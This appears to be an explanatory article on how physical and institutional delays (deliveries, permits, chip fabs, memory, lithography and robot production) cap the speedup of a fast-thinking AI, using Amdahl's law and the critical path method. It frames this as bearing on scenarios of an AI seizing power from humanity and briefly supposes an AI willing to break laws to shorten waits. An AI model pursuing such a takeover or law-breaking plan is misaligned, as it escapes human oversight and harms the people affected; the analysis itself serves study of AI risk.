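# Physical and institutional bottlenecks that limit the advantage of fast-thinking AI

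## Why faster thinking does not speed up everything

An artificial intelligence (AI) on fast hardware can read, plan and write many times faster than a person. But most plans include steps that happen outside the computer, such as building a machine in a factory, shipping goods across an ocean, growing cells in a dish, or waiting for a bank to release money or a person to answer an email. Steps like these are called physical and institutional bottlenecks, and faster thinking does not speed them up. They matter for AI risk because some accounts of how AI systems might take power from humanity assume that the AI would act too quickly for people to respond.

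An AI that thinks 100 times faster than people finishes a plan 100 times sooner only if the plan consists entirely of thinking. If one percent of the original calendar time is waiting that faster thinking cannot shorten, the plan finishes about 50 times sooner. If half the time is waiting, the plan finishes less than 2 times sooner, however fast the AI thinks. The formula behind these figures is simple and old, but the numbers to put into it are hard to find.

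### How fast AI systems think

The speed factor, s, is how many times faster an AI completes the same thinking than a skilled person does. The evidence for its size in 2026 is indirect.

Language models write one token (a fragment of a word) at a time, so their speed is measured in tokens per second. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which ranks 87 models and draws on tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, listed Inception's Mercury 2 first on 7 June, at 1,075 tokens per second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was second at 358, and xAI's Grok 4.3 ran at 212. A comment under the forum essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* equates 50 tokens per second with perhaps 20 words per second, compared with about one word per second for a person typing quickly. By that estimate, Grok 4.3 writes about 85 times faster than the typist, and Mercury 2 about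 430 times faster.

The time a model takes to finish a task depends on how many tokens it needs as well as how fast it produces them, so a slower model can finish first if it needs fewer tokens. A model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and the number of tokens used varies between systems. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the fewest tokens of any agent in its Coding Agent Index while tying for first place.

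The most quoted estimate of AI speed comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It describes a future "powerful AI" that takes in information and acts at "roughly 10x-100x human speed". Amodei based this on a modest comparison between people and the AI systems of the day, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. He added that larger models tend to run more slowly, but that better chips had so far roughly offset this.

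Much larger numbers also circulate, most of them based on hardware. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. Such comparisons usually set a graphics processor's clock speed, about a billion ticks per second, against synapses that fire 1 to 100 times per second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains the problem with this comparison. Nvidia's A100 chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds or so for any matrix multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one that makes good use of the hardware. A typical language model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications, and they have to run in order. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, or about 20 million clock ticks, to produce one token (a fragment of a word). This works out to 50 tokens per second.

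That bound is out of date, since Mercury 2 beats it twentyfold, but the point about clocks still holds. One commenter on the essay argued that purpose-built circuits, with a separate multiplier for every connection in the network, could run a model about a million times faster than a brain. This would need about 2,400 times as much hardware as one copy of GPT-4 then reportedly used. Another participant called the idea speculative, and the commenter conceded that research would hit the limits of the physical world at far lower speedups.

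The model generates its 50 tokens per second one at a time, because each token depends on those before it. A data center can run many copies of the model in parallel, which raises throughput (the amount of work finished per day) but does not reduce latency (the time a single chain of thought takes).

Both effects show up in the port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs that Anthropic bought in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator used a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5 to translate the code from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July, Sumner (2026) reports that the job covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising about 64 copies of the model at a time. He guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. If so, calendar time fell by a factor of about 33.

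At its peak, the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, fast enough to produce the million or so lines of the finished change in 13 hours. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the code took about two of those 11 days, and clearing compiler errors took about 12 hours. Much of the remaining time went to running Bun's test suite on six platforms and fixing failures. Sumner had also forgotten to raise the disk allowance on the rented machine, so a single slow search could freeze disk reads and writes for minutes.

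The new code joined the main version on 14 May, and security reviews and the repair of 19 known regressions followed. Anthropic began shipping it inside its own coding product in June, but Willison (2026) noted that on 19 July it had still not reached a tagged release outside Bun's preview channel. Counting from the first day to that date reduces the speedup from a factor of 33 to less than 5, although this is a little unfair, because a port by hand would also have needed a trial period.

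This case is favorable to AI because translation is close to mechanical and the models could test their work instantly with a suite of over a million checks. Sumner is an Anthropic employee, and the year by hand is his own estimate. The figure of 33 also doesn't measure s, since it combines the speed of each copy with the number of copies and the time spent waiting. For present systems, 100 is a reasonable round value for s. It is the top of Amodei's range, and the exact value matters less than one might expect.

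### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was responding to engineers who hoped to build faster computers by linking many processors together. He pointed out that about 40 percent of the instructions in real workloads were data housekeeping, which has to run in sequence. A dedicated machine might cut this load by a factor of two, though hardly by three. Halving it would leave 20 percent of the original work, so even infinitely fast processors for everything else would make the whole only five times faster. Cutting it to a third would raise the limit to about seven times.

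The 1967 paper contains no equation. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, gives the form now standard among engineers, and with the speed factor in place of the number of processors it reads:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The overall speedup, S, is the plan's original duration divided by its new one. The accelerable share, p, is the fraction of the plan's calendar time that faster thinking can shorten. If the original duration is 1 and the accelerable share goes s times as fast, that share takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p, so S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

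With p = 0.5, the denominator is never below 0.5, so S cannot exceed 2 however fast the AI thinks. With p = 0.9 and s = 100, the new duration is 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, and S is 9.2.

| Accelerable share p | s = 10 | s = 100 | s = 10,000 | Ceiling, 1/(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.9998 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

Past a certain point, a fast thinker gains more from shortening the waits than from thinking faster. In the middle row, speeding up a planner from 100 to 10,000 times human speed raises S by less than one, while keeping it at 100 and halving the waiting raises S from 9.2 to 17.

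The formula can also be used to work backwards from a speedup. If a project finished 33 times sooner, steps that the models could not shorten made up at most 1/33, or about 3 percent, of its original duration. If Sumner's estimate is right, almost all the work of porting Bun could be accelerated, which is a reason not to apply its ratio to plans that involve factories or courts.

A standard objection among computer engineers is that Amdahl's law holds the workload fixed. Gustafson's law, which Lu sets beside Amdahl's, lets the workload grow with the machine. If a planner spends half of a period thinking at 100 times human speed, it gets through 50.5 times as much work as a person would in the same period. An AI that has to wait a month for a delivery can use the time to check its plan or prepare alternatives, which may well improve the plan, but the delivery still takes a month. Amdahl's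 law is the one that applies to how soon a plan finishes, because it measures the time saved, while Gustafson's measures the extra work done. Its weakness is that p is specific to a plan, so a planner that picks a different plan may face a different p.

### How writers on AI have put the point

In "Thinkism", a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticized the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that this belief, which he calls "thinkism", confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can find out how a cell ages by reading everything already in print, because the necessary data do not exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years to give results. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a collider. Simulation does not remove the delay, he argues, because someone has to test the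 simulation against the real thing, which runs at its own pace.

Kelly concludes that readers can relax, but his argument does not establish that. It rules out instant results without estimating the delay, and Kelly himself expects that a very capable AI would speed up discovery. His examples (immortality, fusion, particle physics) are also problems that require new knowledge. Most of his objection does not apply to a plan that uses only what people already know how to do, though such a plan may still have to wait for deliveries and signatures. The scenario that Kelly quotes and mocks, for example, includes a two-day wait for a courier.

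The best-known account of a fast mind is in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a speed superintelligence as a mind that does what a human mind can do, only much faster. His example, reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain. At 10,000 times normal speed it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. Bostrom then imagines an emulation running at 10,000 times normal speed that watches a friend drop a teacup and sees it take several hours to reach the carpet. A one-meter fall takes 0.45 seconds, so it would actually seem to last about 75 minutes. The example illustrates Kelly's point, since thinking faster does not make the cup fall any sooner. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the chapter, records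 Bostrom's suggestion that such a mind might cope in part by being very tiny or by living in a virtual world. Neither helps with a plan to change something in the ordinary-sized world of people. Sandberg (2018) points out that large moving parts respond slowly, and adds that communication has already reached its fundamental speed limit.

Gwern's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers a sealed room from the cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z* in which a year passes for every day outside, a 365-fold speedup. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it. The people inside cannot send a message, order a part or ask a colleague whether they have gone wrong. Amdahl's law also limits the overall gain, because work done outside the room is no faster. If Google locked its Android programmers in the room, they would emerge the next day with a year's worth of new code, but others would still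 have to review it, test it in real conditions and deliver it to customers.

Gwern then turns the comparison around and gives four reasons why software is less confined than the people in the room:

- It can communicate. A web page that loads in one second would seem to take over six minutes, which is tiresome but far better than silence for a year, and the software can switch to another task or slow itself down in the meantime.
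- It draws on the outside world's power plants and chip factories, whereas people in the chamber must carry in everything they need.
- It has access to outside resources as work goes on, and can change itself in ways that a person cannot.
- It does not age, so a year of fast thinking costs it no year of life.

These are four good reasons to expect a fast AI to be useful and productive, and Gwern is right that skeptics often argue as if the AI were shut in the chamber. But none of them makes a given outside step any shorter. An AI that switches tasks can pursue 50 projects at once, but each project still has to wait for its own deliveries.

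Amodei's essay is the most systematic of these. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics: an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He argues that the same is true of intelligence and lists five factors that can limit the benefit of having more of it. The outside world moves at its own speed, and experiments often have to run one after another. The necessary data may be missing. Some systems are so chaotic that more intelligence would not let anyone predict them much further ahead. Laws, habits and governments restrict what can be done. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

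Amodei thinks the factors on this list constrain AI heavily at first, but that over time it finds ways around them, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces an animal experiment. Optimists and pessimists about bottlenecks disagree mainly about how far a planner can avoid slow steps in this way. When Amodei discusses human constraints, he assumes an AI that does not want to break laws or harm people, and treats AI that would do so as a separate question of risk. His discussion therefore leaves out the case that is relevant to an AI trying to take power.

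### Four kinds of delay

Amodei's factors explain why more intelligence may not help. Sorting the waits in a plan by what would shorten them is more useful for judging how long the plan must take.

A *physical floor* is the shortest time that physics, chemistry or biology allows for a step with a given method. A cell culture that takes a week to grow will take a week no matter how much anyone spends. A different method can have a lower floor, but somebody has to find it and show that it works.

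A *queue* is a wait caused by limited capacity, and money or priority can shorten it. The wait for the slow disk in the Bun port was a queue, and Sumner could have removed it by paying for a higher allowance. If a factory has sold its output years ahead, paying more may only push another customer back.

A *rule-set wait* comes from a law, a contract or a procedure, and only changing or waiving the rule removes it. Amodei gives the example of legal requirements on clinical trials. An AI willing to break the law may still have to wait, because the officials and software that apply the rule can hold up the step.

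*Human response time* is the wait for a particular person or group to read, decide or act. It can last minutes or months. An AI can write a more persuasive message or look for somebody else to ask, but whoever it asks still has to read the message.

A single step, such as a drug trial, can involve all four kinds of delay. The illness takes time to run its course, the sponsor waits for a free clinic, the regulator has a set review period, and the paperwork waits until a doctor has time for it. Someone who knows only that the trial lasted six years cannot tell how much of that time a faster thinker could have saved.

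## How to calculate how much of a plan faster thinking can shorten

Steps in a plan can run side by side, so sorting the waits is not enough to calculate how much of the plan faster thinking can shorten. Saving a month on one step brings the finish forward only if nothing else was holding up the plan at the same time. Project planners have used the critical path method since the late 1950s to work out which steps determine the finish date.

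### The critical path method

Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989), in *The origins of CPM*, trace the method to December 1956 and a scheduling project at the chemical company DuPont, which brought in the computer maker Remington Rand Univac. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, presented it at a computer conference. It has five steps:

1. List everything that has to happen, including the waits. Kelley and Walker counted a delivery of materials or an authorization of funds as a job like any other.
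2. Write down how long each job takes and which jobs must finish before it can start.
3. Work forward from the start. A job can start once the last of the jobs it depends on has finished, and its earliest finish is that date plus its own duration. The earliest finish of the final job is the shortest time the whole plan can take.
4. Work backward from that final date. A job must finish before the first of the jobs that depend on it has to start, and its latest start is that date minus its own duration.
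5. Subtract each job's earliest start from its latest start. The difference is its float, the time it can slip without delaying the plan. Jobs with no float form at least one unbroken chain from start to finish, and this chain is the critical path.

The calculation is reliable only if the list of jobs is complete. Adding a forgotten job can lengthen the longest chain or leave it unchanged, but never shorten it, so an outline plan tends to look faster than it is. Experienced planners miss things too. Before the first trial of the method, on a $10 million chemical plant, DuPont's regular schedulers had picked out the deliveries they considered critical. Kelley and Walker's team entered all 156 deliveries and found that only seven were critical, three of which the schedulers had missed.

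### A small factory

Suppose a company wants to open a small factory. Design takes three months. Permits then take four months, followed by eight months of construction and three months of commissioning (starting up and testing the plant). Once the design is ready, the company can also order the equipment, which arrives nine months later, and begin the control software, which takes 11 months. It needs both before commissioning can start.

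"Thinking" here means any work an AI could do on a computer. That covers all the design and software work, one month of the permit step (preparing the application) and one month of commissioning (interpreting the test results). The durations are illustrative.

| Step | Starts after | Months | Of which thinking | Earliest start | Latest start | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | – | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
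| Permits | Design | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Building | Permits | 8 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Equipment delivery | Design | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Software | Design | 11 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Commissioning | Building, equipment, software | 3 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The equipment arrives at month 12, the software is ready at month 14 and the building at month 15. Commissioning has to wait for the building, so the factory opens at month 18. The critical path runs through design, permits, building and commissioning.

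If an AI does all the thinking at 100 times human speed, design takes 0.03 months, permits 3.01, building still 8 and commissioning 2.01. The factory opens after 13.05 months, so the whole plan runs 1.38 times as fast. An infinitely fast AI would need 13 months, about a day and a half less. An AI only 10 times as fast as people would need 13.5 months, saving 4.5 of the 5 months that faster thinking can save in this plan.

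Cutting the software work from 11 months to about three days does not bring the opening forward. It only raises the software's float from one month to almost 12.

In Amdahl's law, p is the share of the critical path spent on thinking. Here that is five of 18 months, or 28 percent, and p = 0.28 gives the correct speedup of 1.38. Adding up all six steps instead gives 38 months of work, of which 16 are thinking, or 42 percent. With p = 0.42, the formula gives a speedup of 1.7 and an opening after about 10.5 months, before the building is finished.

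Counting total work instead of calendar time can also understate the speedup. Suppose a plan consists of 10 months of design followed by five two-month deliveries, all ordered on the same day. The plan takes 12 months because the deliveries overlap, and at s = 100 it takes 2.1 months, so the speedup is 5.7. A calculation based on total work, half of which is thinking, would give a speedup of just under 2.

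Duraisamy takes a similar shortcut in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. He divides the obstacles to progress in a field into deep intelligence, routine labor, experiments, capital, and verification and regulation. He guesses that AI could address perhaps 30 percent of the bottleneck in commercial aviation, and concludes that even perfect AI would speed it up by about 1.4 times. The arithmetic is right, but 30 percent of the obstacles may not take up 30 percent of the time. Duraisamy warns that his categories overlap and that their proportions could change. The figure is reasonable as a rough mental model, but it does not support his stronger statement that aviation could "under no circumstances" reach a tenfold speedup.

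### What complicates the calculation

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal projects, warns in its *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) that the critical path can change. Amdahl's formula worked for the factory only because the critical path there happens to be the same at both speeds.

Suppose the company pays for a larger crew that puts up the building in five months instead of eight. The building is now ready at month 12, but the software still takes until month 14, so the factory opens at month 17, only one month sooner. The critical path now runs through the software, and 15 of its 17 months are thinking. The AI finishes the software within days but then has to wait for the equipment, so the factory opens at month 11.04, a speedup of only 1.5. Amdahl's formula with p = 0.88 gives 7.9 because it leaves out the wait for the equipment. It is safer to shorten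 the thinking part of each step separately and then look for the longest chain again.

In 1959, Walker told a questioner from Boeing that compressing a schedule adds critical paths and doesn't entirely remove the old one. This makes sense for a planner who pays for every day saved, who has no reason to keep shortening one chain of steps alone once another is equally long. But faster thinking shortens every thinking step at once, whether or not that shortens the plan, so a critical chain can become shorter than another and no longer determine how long the plan takes.

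Spending more money can shorten some steps, but only down to a limit. Kelley and Walker gave each job a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a "crash" duration, the shortest possible. For some jobs, the two are the same. GAO gives the example of testing a satellite in a vacuum chamber, which takes the same number of days no matter how many engineers monitor it.

For the $10 million plant, Kelley and Walker calculated that DuPont could finish two months early at no extra cost. Finishing another two months earlier would add just 1 percent to the variable direct cost, because only about 10 percent of the jobs were critical and needed to be sped up. These savings were only calculated, since the trial ran alongside the real project and did not direct it.

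DuPont used the method at its Louisville works, where it had to stop production regularly for overhauls. The average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, mainly because of better analysis, and Kelley and Walker expected it to fall to 78 once crews also sped up the critical jobs. They were reporting on their own invention, but the result is plausible. Better planning shortened a physical job by about a quarter without anyone thinking faster. An AI could also find savings like this, which p does not include because the formula takes the order of the steps as given. These savings run out once the work is in its best order.

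The basic method also assumes there are enough workers. One DuPont schedule needed 27 mechanics when only eight were available, and rescheduling the work for eight made the critical path about 20 percent longer. Extra copies of an AI do not help with a shortage of mechanics.

Kelley and Walker's diagrams contain no loops, so a planner who expects to repeat a step has to enter each round separately. Suppose the factory passes its tests only on the fourth attempt, and each attempt takes one month of thinking and two months of trials. Commissioning then takes 12 months at human speed and just over eight at s = 100. The whole plan falls from 27 months to about 19, a speedup of 1.4 times. This is barely different from the speedup with a single attempt, but the trials, which faster thinking cannot shorten, now take eight months instead of two.

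**Uncertain durations.** A small delay can make a chain with little float critical. In GAO's example, two chains must both finish before a milestone, and each has a 60 percent chance of being on time. If delays in the chains are independent, the chance that both are on time is 36 percent, and adding a third such chain lowers it to 22 percent. GAO calls this merge bias, and it is one reason even well-made schedules overrun. Kelley and Walker had noticed a related problem in PERT, the system the US Navy developed for its Polaris missile program. PERT used the average duration of each job, which makes every predicted date too early.

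In the factory plan, software has only one month of float. Suppose there is an even chance that it takes the human team 14 months instead of 11. The team then opens the factory at month 18 or 20, for an average of 19. The AI's opening date stays the same, because it does the three extra months of human programming in less than a day. The speedup therefore rises from 1.38 to about 1.46. Uncertainty about how long thinking steps take increases the AI's advantage, while a late delivery or a slow permit office can delay both the AI and the human team.

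Planners usually deal with uncertainty by simulating the schedule thousands of times with random task durations. GAO did this for a veterans' medical center in Las Vegas that was due by 29 August 2011, and the median simulated finish was 1 March 2012. The government accepted the building on 14 December 2011, so the project was late, but by less than the simulated median.

**Coordination.** According to Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. The US Government Accountability Office says only that complex activities may take longer as more people join, because they have to communicate and coordinate more.

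A toy model gives an idea of when this matters for AI. Suppose a job would take one worker W months, n workers share it equally, and each extra worker adds c months of coordination. The job then takes

W/n + c(n − 1)

months. With W = 11 and c = 0.1, the best team has 10 or 11 people and finishes in two months, while a team of 20 needs almost two and a half. If AI systems handle both the work and the coordination at 100 times human speed, both terms shrink together and the best team size stays the same. But suppose a person has to approve every hand-off. Then W falls to 0.11 while c stays at 0.1, and a single AI finishes in 0.11 months, sooner than two of them, which need 0.155. The 64 copies of the model in the Bun port could work side by side largely because an automatic test suite checked their output.

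### Doing more in the same time

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) answered skeptics who used Amdahl's law to argue against computers with very many processors. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the work was serial, which would limit the speedup to about 110 to 200 under Amdahl's formula, but the group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

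Gustafson pointed out that people who get a more powerful computer usually give it a bigger problem, such as one with a finer grid or more time steps, and let it run for about as long as before. His group had done the same, rather than running the original problem a thousand times faster. The time spent loading the program and reading and writing data does not grow with the problem, so the serial part becomes a smaller share of the work.

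If a planner spends a share q of a period thinking at speed factor s, the amount of work done compared with a person is

(1 − q) + q × s

The share q is the fraction of the calendar spent thinking after thinking has sped up, whereas p in Amdahl's law is the fraction before. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that the two laws are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding both. Lu likewise converts one into the other. In the earlier example, with q = 0.5 and s = 100, the result was 50.5. A person would need 50 periods for the thinking and half a period for the rest, so thinking would take about 99 percent of the person's time. Amdahl's law with that share also gives 50.5.

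If the company keeps its 18-month schedule and lets the AI think for all five months of thinking time on the critical path, it gets 500 months of design and analysis, or more than 40 years' worth. By Gustafson's formula, the company has done 28.5 times as much work, but the factory opens no sooner. This measure suits a laboratory that wants as many results as possible each year, not a company that wants to open its factory quickly.

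Extra thinking can still shorten a project by improving the plan. If 40 years of analysis reduced the four rounds of commissioning to two, the factory would open after about 15 months, compared with 19 for an infinitely fast AI that still needed four rounds. How many rounds the analysis could remove is an empirical question. Analysis can catch mistakes that the designers could deduce from what they already know, but not a fault that appears only when the machines run.

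### Shifting effort to what has become cheap

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed division of work, but people tend to do more of a task when it becomes faster. Suppose a company spends half its project time on analysis and half on field trials, one after the other, and AI makes the analysis 10 times faster. Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.8, and a maximum of 2 however fast the analysis becomes. But the company chose that division when analysis was slow. Now it might do three times as much analysis and only half the trials. The analysis would then take 15% of the original project time and the trials 25%, making the whole project 2.5 times as fast, which is more than the supposed maximum of 2.

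This objection is sound, and it can apply even when the goal is to finish early, because some steps only look like bottlenecks. Companies may run some trials because they were once good value, even though the project could succeed without them. In AI research, better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of computing hardware, at least for a while, even if the two contributed equally to progress in the past.

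The benefit of more thinking depends on whether it can replace a slow step on the critical path. In the factory example, extra design work does not replace the eight months of construction, and a longer application does not remove the three-month wait for the permit. Using more thinking to shorten the equipment delivery would save no time, because the equipment already arrives before the building is ready.

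The trials during commissioning are a better candidate. Suppose 20 months of simulation could replace one month of trials. No human team would accept that exchange, but an AI with s = 100 would finish the simulation in 0.2 months. The factory would open after 12.25 months instead of 13.05, and the speedup would rise from 1.38 to 1.47. If the rules require the physical trials anyway, the company saves no time unless someone changes or waives those rules.

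## Waiting for chips, robots and power equipment

The equipment for the factory in the earlier example took nine months to arrive and could have come three months later without delaying the opening. Many buyers in 2026 wait far longer. An AI would need chips and power equipment to run more copies of itself, and robots to do without human hands. Lead times (the time from order to delivery) are long for all three, but they include a good deal of queueing on top of the minimum time that is physically required.

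### Chips

A chip factory, or fab, builds many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer, one layer at a time. The doctoral thesis *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), which uses data from a Bosch fab in Germany, describes wafers moving in lots of 25 through hundreds of steps. For the advanced 3-nanometer generation, a wafer goes through 1,500 to 2,000 steps over three to four months, according to Meishi Journal's *3奈米晶圓廠建廠時程大解密*, which is not an especially strong source. Rapidus, a Japanese company that plans to begin mass production in 2027, says 120 days is typical for the newer 2-nanometer generation.

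Wafers spend much of this time waiting. If a machine processes wafers one at a time and takes two minutes for each, a lot of 25 stays there for 50 minutes, and each wafer is idle for 48 of them. Lots also queue for busy machines. Rapidus processes every wafer singly, so it doesn't have to wait to fill large batches. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company promises to cut the 120 days to 50, and to 15 for "hot lots", urgent orders that get priority. Slides by Kazunari Ishimaru of Rapidus cite a simulation from 2000 in which single-wafer machines and lots of 13 reduced the cycle time by 60 percent.

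If Rapidus can deliver a prioritized batch of wafers (a "hot lot") in 15 days, the minimum time physically needed to make a wafer is at most an eighth of the usual cycle time. The company has not yet shown this at volume, and a fab can't give every lot priority.

A shorter cycle delivers the first chips sooner but does not by itself increase the number of chips a fab makes per day. The number of wafers inside a fab equals the number it finishes per day multiplied by the days each one spends there. A fab that finishes 1,000 wafers a day on a 120-day cycle holds 120,000 wafers. On a 50-day cycle it would hold 50,000 and still finish 1,000 a day.

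The cycle time matters most while engineers are still learning to make a new chip. Many of the first chips don't work, so they have to trace the faults, adjust the process and run more wafers. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts the time from tapeout (handing the finished design to the fab) to a commercially acceptable yield (the share of chips that work) at about a year for advanced generations, up from three to six months for older ones. Rapidus aims to return to three to six months. That target is at least consistent with its promised 50-day cycle, since about three 120-day cycles fit into a year and three 50-day cycles would take five months. The comparison is crude because fabs start new lots before the old ones come out.

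An AI processor also needs packaging, which connects it to its memory in a single unit. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* notes that a shortage of packaging capacity can delay deliveries even when the chips are ready. In October 2026, C. C. Wei, head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said that demand for its CoWoS packaging still exceeded supply despite large additions to capacity every year (NOWnews, *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*, 2026).

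Memory is even scarcer. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, and SK Hynix in South Korea is the largest supplier. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects the shortage of memory chips to last until the end of 2030, according to 金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). Chey Tae-won, chairman of the parent company, said the industry's wafer supply was more than 20 percent short and adding more would take at least four to five years. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) lists an SK Hynix packaging plant due at the end of 2027 and plants from Samsung and Micron due in 2028.

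Both men sell memory, and a forecast of scarcity supports its price. Investors seem less sure. In late October, SK Hynix's shares were just over 50 percent below their mid-year peak, despite record revenue. If spending on AI falls, the queue could clear even if planning doesn't improve. The company's contracts are better evidence for the next two years. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. For a new customer, this part of the delay is a rule-set wait, because that capacity becomes available only if someone gives up or breaks a contract.

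**Lithography.** Fabs cannot expand without lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, cost about $200 million each and come only from the Dutch company ASML. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 68 a year (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). ASML plans to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and another 30 percent in 2028, but it still expects to fall short of demand in both years (Sterling and Vifflin, *ASML will be unable to meet AI-driven customer demand in 2027, 2028*, 2026). Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

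Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) describes how ASML hopes to catch up with demand. It had planned for 110 EUV machines a year by 2028 and may add about a dozen more. It is also shortening assembly times, introducing faster models and upgrading customers' existing machines. The first phase of its new manufacturing site in Eindhoven will not open until 2029. Faster engineering could help with all of this except the construction, and the upgrades are especially useful because they raise output without a new machine.

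A new chipmaking machine takes time to start producing chips after it arrives. TSMC has finished the building for its second fab in Arizona and is installing equipment there, with mass production due in the third quarter of 2027. Once production starts, the wafers must still be processed and the chips packaged. A buyer who needs new capacity has to wait for each of these steps in turn, unlike a buyer who can get existing chips.

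### Robots

Most estimates of how quickly robot production could grow are guesses. The most careful estimate comes from the research institute Epoch AI. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work. They look at past jumps in demand for complex products and at the factories and components that a much larger robot industry would need.

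They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, rather than a superintelligent AI, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Their figures therefore describe what people could do with strong demand and plenty of money, and are not an upper limit for AI.

The table gives their estimates of output in 2025 and of the yearly rates the industry could reach by the end of 2030 if demand jumps at the end of 2027.

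| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Achievable rate, end of 2030 | Higher range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | – | – |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | – | – |

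The higher range is the central estimate for quadrupeds. It is plausible for humanoids if gearbox production expands aggressively, but anything above 15 million would require unusual luck.

Denain and Rivière don't trust a simple extension of the humanoid trend, which gives about 75 million robots a year in 2031. The trend starts from a few hundred machines, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can do little useful work. Quadrupeds are a better guide because customers already use them for inspection and security.

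**Lessons from past surges.** For each historical case, the table compares annual output growth before and after demand jumped. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled in a year. The last column shows the multiplier after the jump divided by the multiplier before it.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
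| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a surge in demand multiplies the yearly growth factor of output by 1.4 to 2.2. At that pace, output of quadrupeds would double every five to eight months, and output of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months. For humanoids, they assume that the doubling time lengthens to nine months and output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. After three years of the faster growth, output would be 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

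The result is very sensitive to the choice of cases, because the calculation compounds the ratio three times. Humanoid output would reach only about 5 million a year with the ratio for drones, but more than 300 million with the ratio for synthetic rubber. The higher figure is not credible, because the rubber industry started from almost nothing and still took four years to build, even with huge government funding.

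Wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, an advantage that robot makers would lack. But robots that could replace much of the world's manual labor would attract more money than any product in the table. Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether the comparison is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The second approach gives lower numbers for humanoids. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory in China would take six to nine months at best, and more usually 10 to 12, while one in most Western countries would take two years or more. Converting an existing car plant in the West can take six to 10 months, and Ford's in Louisville took eight to 10. Denain and Rivière expect that much of 2028 would be spent building capacity, leaving about two years of full-speed production before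 the end of 2030.

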